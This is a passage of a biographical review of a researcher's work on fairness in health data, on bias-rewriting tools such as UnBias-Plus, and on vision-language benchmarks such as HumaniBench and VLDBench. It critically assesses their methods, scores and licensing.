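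### Fairness in health data

Raza applied a similar approach to hospital records in June 2022. *A Machine Learning Model for Predicting, Diagnosing, and Mitigating Health Disparities* (Raza, 2022) uses American records from 1999 to 2008 to predict which diabetes patients would return to hospital. Like the Dbias paper, it argues for removing bias from the data before training a model. The Dbias paper names health science as another field where people could use its package.

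The hospital system first checks for differences by age, gender and race. If it finds any, it gives each record a weight before training:

weight = expected share of records / actual share of records

The expected share is what the data would contain if group and outcome were unrelated. If half the patients are women and 20% of all patients return to hospital, women who return should make up 10% of the records. If they make up only 8%, each of their records gets a weight of 1.25. Raza found that this weighting made the predictions fairer but less accurate.

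In April 2023, she set out the wider argument in *Connecting Fairness in Machine Learning with Public Health Equity* (Raza, 2023), warning that models can amplify inequalities already present in health data. One of her examples is a study of medical records in which African American patients were less likely than others to receive a genetic test for a cancer, although they had a higher rate of the disease. A model trained on those records could repeat the pattern. She recommends checking for bias at every stage, from preparing the data to monitoring the finished system, and warns that corrections can introduce new errors.

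The paper is a guide for public health workers and has no experiments of its own. It mistakenly defines "equal opportunity" as equal false positive rates across groups, which could mislead these readers. The standard definition compares true positive rates, the share of actual cases that a model finds in each group.

Raza also tested for such differences that month in a paper that gives the Vector Institute as her affiliation. In *Auditing ICU Readmission Rates in an Clinical Database* (2023), she trained several models to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The models' error rates differed by gender, ethnicity, language and type of health insurance.

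## Bias tools and model evaluation at the Vector Institute

Raza's work at Vector has two main parts. One continues from Dbias, with tools that find and rewrite biased wording. The other tests vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. In both, she and her colleagues use language models to label examples or score results, so many of the published figures depend partly on one model's judgement of another's output.

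### Earlier debiasing tools

In *NBIAS* (2023), Raza and her co-authors gave biased wording its own entity label, BIAS, and described the process from collecting text to testing a model.

UnBIAS, a toolkit from December 2023, uses three models in sequence to classify a text, mark its biased words and rewrite it. Vector Institute's *UnBIAS Toolkit Documentation* says the toolkit is based on BERT, RoBERTa and Meta's Llama 2. In *Neutralizing Bias in AI*, Coatsworth and Raza (2023) give the example "Men are naturally better than women at sports". The toolkit's version begins "Individuals of different genders can excel in sports" and credits skill, training and dedication. They write that rewriting shouldn't change the original meaning, but this rewrite replaces one claim with another.

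The stated aim of MBIAS (2024), by Raza, Ananya Raval and Veronica Chatrath, was to keep the context. Raza's website lists the paper under WASSA, a workshop at that year's Association for Computational Linguistics conference.

### How UnBias-Plus works

Vector released UnBias-Plus on 30 June 2026. In the press release, Raza said "the people most harmed by biased language are often the last to know". Her examples were a patient who never sees the assumptions in their clinical notes and a job applicant who doesn't know why they keep getting rejected. She also wanted developers to remove bias from training data before a model learns it.

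Raza is the last author and contact for *UnBias-Plus* (Radwan, ElKady and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes two released models, fine-tuned from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and the smaller Qwen3.5-4B. Raza's website names Qwen3-4B instead. Vector has tested versions based on that model, but the paper doesn't include them among the released models.

Dbias and UnBIAS split the work between several models. UnBias-Plus gets the whole analysis from one model, and ordinary software handles the rest:

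1. The software puts the text into a prompt with instructions for the model.
2. The model writes its analysis in a fixed format. It labels the text biased or unbiased, lists each biased phrase and rewrites the whole text. Each phrase comes with a type of bias, a severity rating, a short explanation and a suggested replacement.
3. The software reads the answer and checks that it fits the format.
4. It works out where each phrase occurs in the original, so that a web page can highlight it.
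5. The user gets the highlighted text or a data file.

The model writes an explanation alongside each verdict. These explanations can help an editor assess a flag, but they don't reliably show how the model reached its verdict.

Vector Institute's *FAQ* lists seven types of bias: loaded language, dehumanising framing, false generalisations, framing bias, softened or hardened wording, politically charged terms and sensationalism. The Vector Institute's documentation applies some of them to a sentence about a senator's tax plan:

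| Original wording | Type and severity | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| "reckless tax scheme" | Loaded language, high | "proposed tax plan" |
| "devastate" | Loaded language, high | "significantly affect" |
| "everyone knows" | Framing, medium | "commentators have noted" |
| "always" | Framing, medium | "often" |

According to the documentation, rewriting preserves the factual content, but two of these changes alter it. "Significantly affect" could describe a benefit as easily as a harm. "Commentators have noted" adds a source that isn't in the original, which in a news article would be a made-up attribution.

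### Test results

Radwan and colleagues tested both models on 350 items from BABE, a set of news texts that experts had labelled for bias. Half the items were biased. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, gave most of the scores.

| Measure | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bias removed from biased items | 57.5% | 60.6% |
| Meaning kept, out of 5 | 4.09 | 4.18 |
| Labelled biased words that the model flagged | 85% | 71% |
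| Handling of unbiased items, mean out of 5 | 3.44 | 4.16 |
| Handling of unbiased items, median out of 5 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Rate of invented content | 5.3% | 3.6% |

About 40% of the bias remained after rewriting, according to GPT-4o-mini's scores. The smaller model found more of the biased words, but it also flagged much more neutral text. On the Vector Institute's online leaderboard for the tool, an unbiased item scores 5 if the model does not flag it and 2 if the model flags it as biased. The smaller model's median score of 2 therefore means that it wrongly flagged more than half of the unbiased items. If every unbiased item scored either 2 or 5, the larger model's mean score would imply that it wrongly flagged about 28% of them.

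The leaderboard covers ten versions of the model, and six of them have a median of 2. It lists the 60.6% and the median of 5 under a version called "Legacy", and lists the original Qwen3-8B UnBias-Plus separately with a median of 2. Anyone installing the tool should check which version they have, because the better results may belong to another one.

The paper doesn't compare UnBias-Plus with the earlier tools or with an ordinary Qwen model, so it doesn't show how much the fine-tuning helped. It also doesn't report how often GPT-4o-mini's scores matched those of human readers.

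The tests don't cover the uses that Raza described at the launch. In its release, Vector sensibly suggests changing "noncompliant patient refused medication" in a clinical note to "patient declined medication". But Vector fine-tuned the models mainly on English news, and Radwan and colleagues write that other fields require retraining. A hospital or employer would need to run its own tests before using the tool, which also doesn't check facts.

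The licence also needs checking. Vector calls the tool free and open-source, but according to the paper, version 0.1.6 is limited to academic users and Vector's sponsors and partners. *unbias-plus*, the PyPI download page for version 0.1.5, lists the much more permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

### Who decides what is neutral

The training data includes many political articles. Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and datasets, shows some of them with their neutral versions:

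- One article said that a "liberal filmmaker" had presented herself as a "conservative supporter" to question Supreme Court justices. The neutral version removes both political labels, so readers can't tell that she was hiding her politics.
- Another called a Washington council member a "former unsuccessful mayoral candidate". The neutral version drops "unsuccessful", although the explanation beside it admits that the word is factual.
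- In a third, a former cabinet secretary called ceasefire talks "another election-year gambit". The neutral version changes this to "a political strategy during an election year", but keeps the quotation marks and his name.

The third example is the most serious for a newsroom because it teaches the model to attribute words to someone who didn't say them. The tool on the Vector Institute's public demo page makes a similar change. In the sample sentence, a committee described an applicant as "bossy", and the tool replaces this with "authoritative", which turns the committee's criticism into something close to praise.

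The developers say a person should make the final decision. In its FAQ, Vector calls bias subjective and the results "indicative rather than definitive". Radwan and colleagues describe the tool as an assistant for reviewing text, not "a final authority on neutrality or fairness". They note that communities may read the same phrase differently, and they want users to be able to inspect, contest and revise the output.

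This is a reasonable rule for using the tool, but it doesn't explain whose idea of neutrality the model learned. The FAQ mentions expert labels and neutral versions written by people, but it doesn't describe those people's politics or how often they agreed. Spinde and colleagues published both details for MBIC, the dataset used to build Dbias.

### HumaniBench

HumaniBench is the most detailed of Raza's tests of vision-language models. Raza, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *HumaniBench*, set out seven principles: fairness, ethics, understanding, reasoning, language inclusivity, empathy and robustness. They measure these with seven tasks:

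| Task | What the model does | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Scene understanding | Answers open questions about a scene | 13,600 |
| Instance identity | Answers questions about one person or object | 1,400 |
| Multiple choice | Picks one of four answers | 1,800 |
| Multilinguality | Answers questions in 11 languages | 13,800 |
| Visual grounding | Gives the position of a described person or object | 285 |
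| Empathetic captioning | Writes a factual and a compassionate caption | 204 |
| Image resilience | Answers questions about blurred or damaged images | 1,500 |

The benchmark has about 32,000 items but only about 1,500 different images, taken from news articles published between April and September 2024. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, drafted captions, questions and labels for people's age, gender, race, occupation and sport. Ten volunteers with expertise in computer science, ethics, social science or psychology then corrected or rejected the drafts, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements. Native speakers helped with the translations.

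Raza and colleagues tested 13 open models and two closed ones, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The table gives scores out of 100 for the top four models overall, the most robust and the lowest-ranked. The scores cover models available by 2025 and don't indicate how current ones would do.

| Principle | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Phi-4 | Qwen-2.5-7B | LLaVA-v1.6 | DeepSeek VL2-small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
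| Fairness | 61.1 | 61.0 | 59.2 | 63.1 | 59.7 | 48.8 |
| Ethics | 99.0 | 98.9 | 98.2 | 96.5 | 94.4 | 90.6 |
| Understanding | 74.8 | 73.5 | 78.6 | 84.9 | 80.3 | 54.8 |
| Reasoning | 79.2 | 78.8 | 77.4 | 67.1 | 68.1 | 61.6 |
| Language | 62.5 | 62.2 | 61.3 | 57.4 | 55.4 | 49.1 |
| Empathy | 90.5 | 89.5 | 79.0 | 73.8 | 66.3 | 59.3 |
| Robustness | 50.9 | 57.2 | 45.7 | 53.6 | 60.6 | 55.7 |

GPT-4o and Gemini led on ethics, reasoning, language and empathy, while open models led on fairness, understanding and robustness. Every model did worse in languages with less training data. GPT-4o, for example, fell from 64.6% in English to 58.1% in Tamil. Damaged images lowered scores more. LLaVA kept the most of its original accuracy, 77.5%, while GPT-4o kept 62%.

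On the visual grounding task, Qwen's boxes overlapped closely with the correct ones, but GPT-4o gave no box for 73% of the images. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that a low score on this task may come from trouble with the output format rather than poor vision.

#### Problems with the scores

The fairness score has the most serious problem. According to the formula in the appendix, it averages a model's accuracy on questions about age, gender, race, occupation and sport, which hides gaps between them. A model that was right 90% of the time on one attribute and 30% on another would score the same as one that was right 60% of the time on both. The published breakdown compares accuracy across attributes but not across groups within an attribute, such as Black people and white people.

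The models were least accurate on race, averaging 59.8% in scene understanding, compared with 66.9% for age. But these questions require a model to infer race from a photograph, and the benchmark counts "Uncertain" as a wrong answer. A model that gives this answer therefore gets a lower fairness score, though its ethics score is unaffected. Raza and colleagues say the race labels reflect only how people look to others, and they advise care in using these results.

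GPT-4o's first place also calls for caution, because the model drafted the items it later answered. Raza and colleagues list this as a weakness, although people finalised every label. An unnamed language model scored the open answers for bias, coherence and empathy, and the paper doesn't report how often its scores matched human ratings.

The published scores also don't fit the method described. The paper describes rescaling each measure so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 100. Robustness has only one measure, so its scores should run from 0 to 100, but they run from 35.1 to 60.6. The published figures may be averages of unscaled results.

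The abstract also overstates one finding. It reports gains of 8–12% from step-by-step prompting and "test-time scaling", which normally means giving a model more computation while it answers. In the experiments, step-by-step prompting added 2 to 4 percentage points in scene understanding. The larger gains, of 5 to 11 points, came from switching to bigger models.

Raza's website lists HumaniBench both in the EMNLP 2025 *Findings* and as a NeurIPS 2025 poster. The preprint has no publication notice from either conference, and the Vector Institute's *Publications* page lists it only as a preprint, so it is safest to cite it as one.

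### VLDBench

*VLDBench* (Raza, Vayani et al., 2025) tested whether models could detect disinformation in 31,339 news articles, each with an image. GPT-4o labelled every article as likely or unlikely to contain disinformation, and 22 experts reviewed the labels. The best of 19 models, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, was right 74.8% of the time. However, 57.1% of the articles are labelled "likely", and the sources include the *Financial Times*, the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. The paper defines disinformation as intentionally deceptive, and it's hard to believe that most of these articles meet that definition. The labels probably reflect slanted or emotional presentation as well. According to Raza's website, *Information Fusion* published the study in 2026. One of the training sets for UnBias-Plus comes from VLDBench.

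### AI agents, energy use and AIXPERT

*TRiSM for Agentic AI* (2025), a review with Raza as first author, covers systems in which several language models plan and act together. It groups measures for managing their risks under explainability, model operations, application security and model privacy.

In *Position*, Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues (2026) propose that developers report the energy use, carbon emissions and water use of models adapted from open ones, so that others can add them up. They estimate that adapting Llama 3 has used 0.5 to 3 times as much computing as training the original. But the 146 adaptations they cite would account for only about 1%, even at their highest figure for computing per model, so they must be assuming thousands more.

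The paper has the notice of the main ICML 2026 proceedings, so it is a full conference paper. Raza's website also lists it under ICML's GREEN-AI workshop and names her as a keynote speaker there, which probably explains why it is described as both a conference paper and a workshop paper. The website is the only source for its "spotlight" status.

The EU project AIXPERT aims to make AI systems explainable, accountable and transparent. The Vector Institute's team includes Raza, Raval, Aravind Narayanan, Sindhuja Chaduvula and Ahmed Radwan. The project helped fund HumaniBench and UnBias-Plus. Raza's website lists the grant as €515,000, which is probably Vector's share.

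### Collaborators and public statements

Several colleagues co-wrote more than one of Raza's papers from Vector. Narayanan and Vahid Reza Khazaie worked on HumaniBench and VLDBench, and Radwan worked on HumaniBench, UnBias-Plus and the paper on energy use. Deval Pandya co-wrote HumaniBench and the energy paper. Chatrath and Marcelo Lotif wrote a 2024 paper with Raza on whether language models can reliably label political facts. Outside Vector, Ashmal Vayani and Mubarak Shah of the University of Central Florida worked on HumaniBench and VLDBench.

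Raza also still publishes with Ding, most recently a 2026 survey in *ACM Computing Surveys* of recommender systems that use written reviews.

Raza discussed accuracy and fairness on the podcast *Mutual Connections*. The host, Mashatian, summarized the conversation in *Algorithmic Trade-offs Between Accuracy and Fairness in Responsible AI*. According to the summary, they talked about Raza's path from news recommendation to work on fairness, and the difficulty of combining high accuracy with fairness and diversity. Her doctoral tradeoff score dealt with a similar conflict. The summary also lists techniques they discussed, including adjusting the training data and adding fairness constraints to a model.

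On AI governance, Raza's website lists a panel at a AAAI workshop in Singapore in January 2026, but doesn't record what she said. Her position is clearer in the paper on energy use, in which she and her co-authors want reporting to be voluntary, with community expectations encouraging developers to take part. They accept rough estimates and don't propose auditing individual projects, partly so that small teams can keep building on open models.
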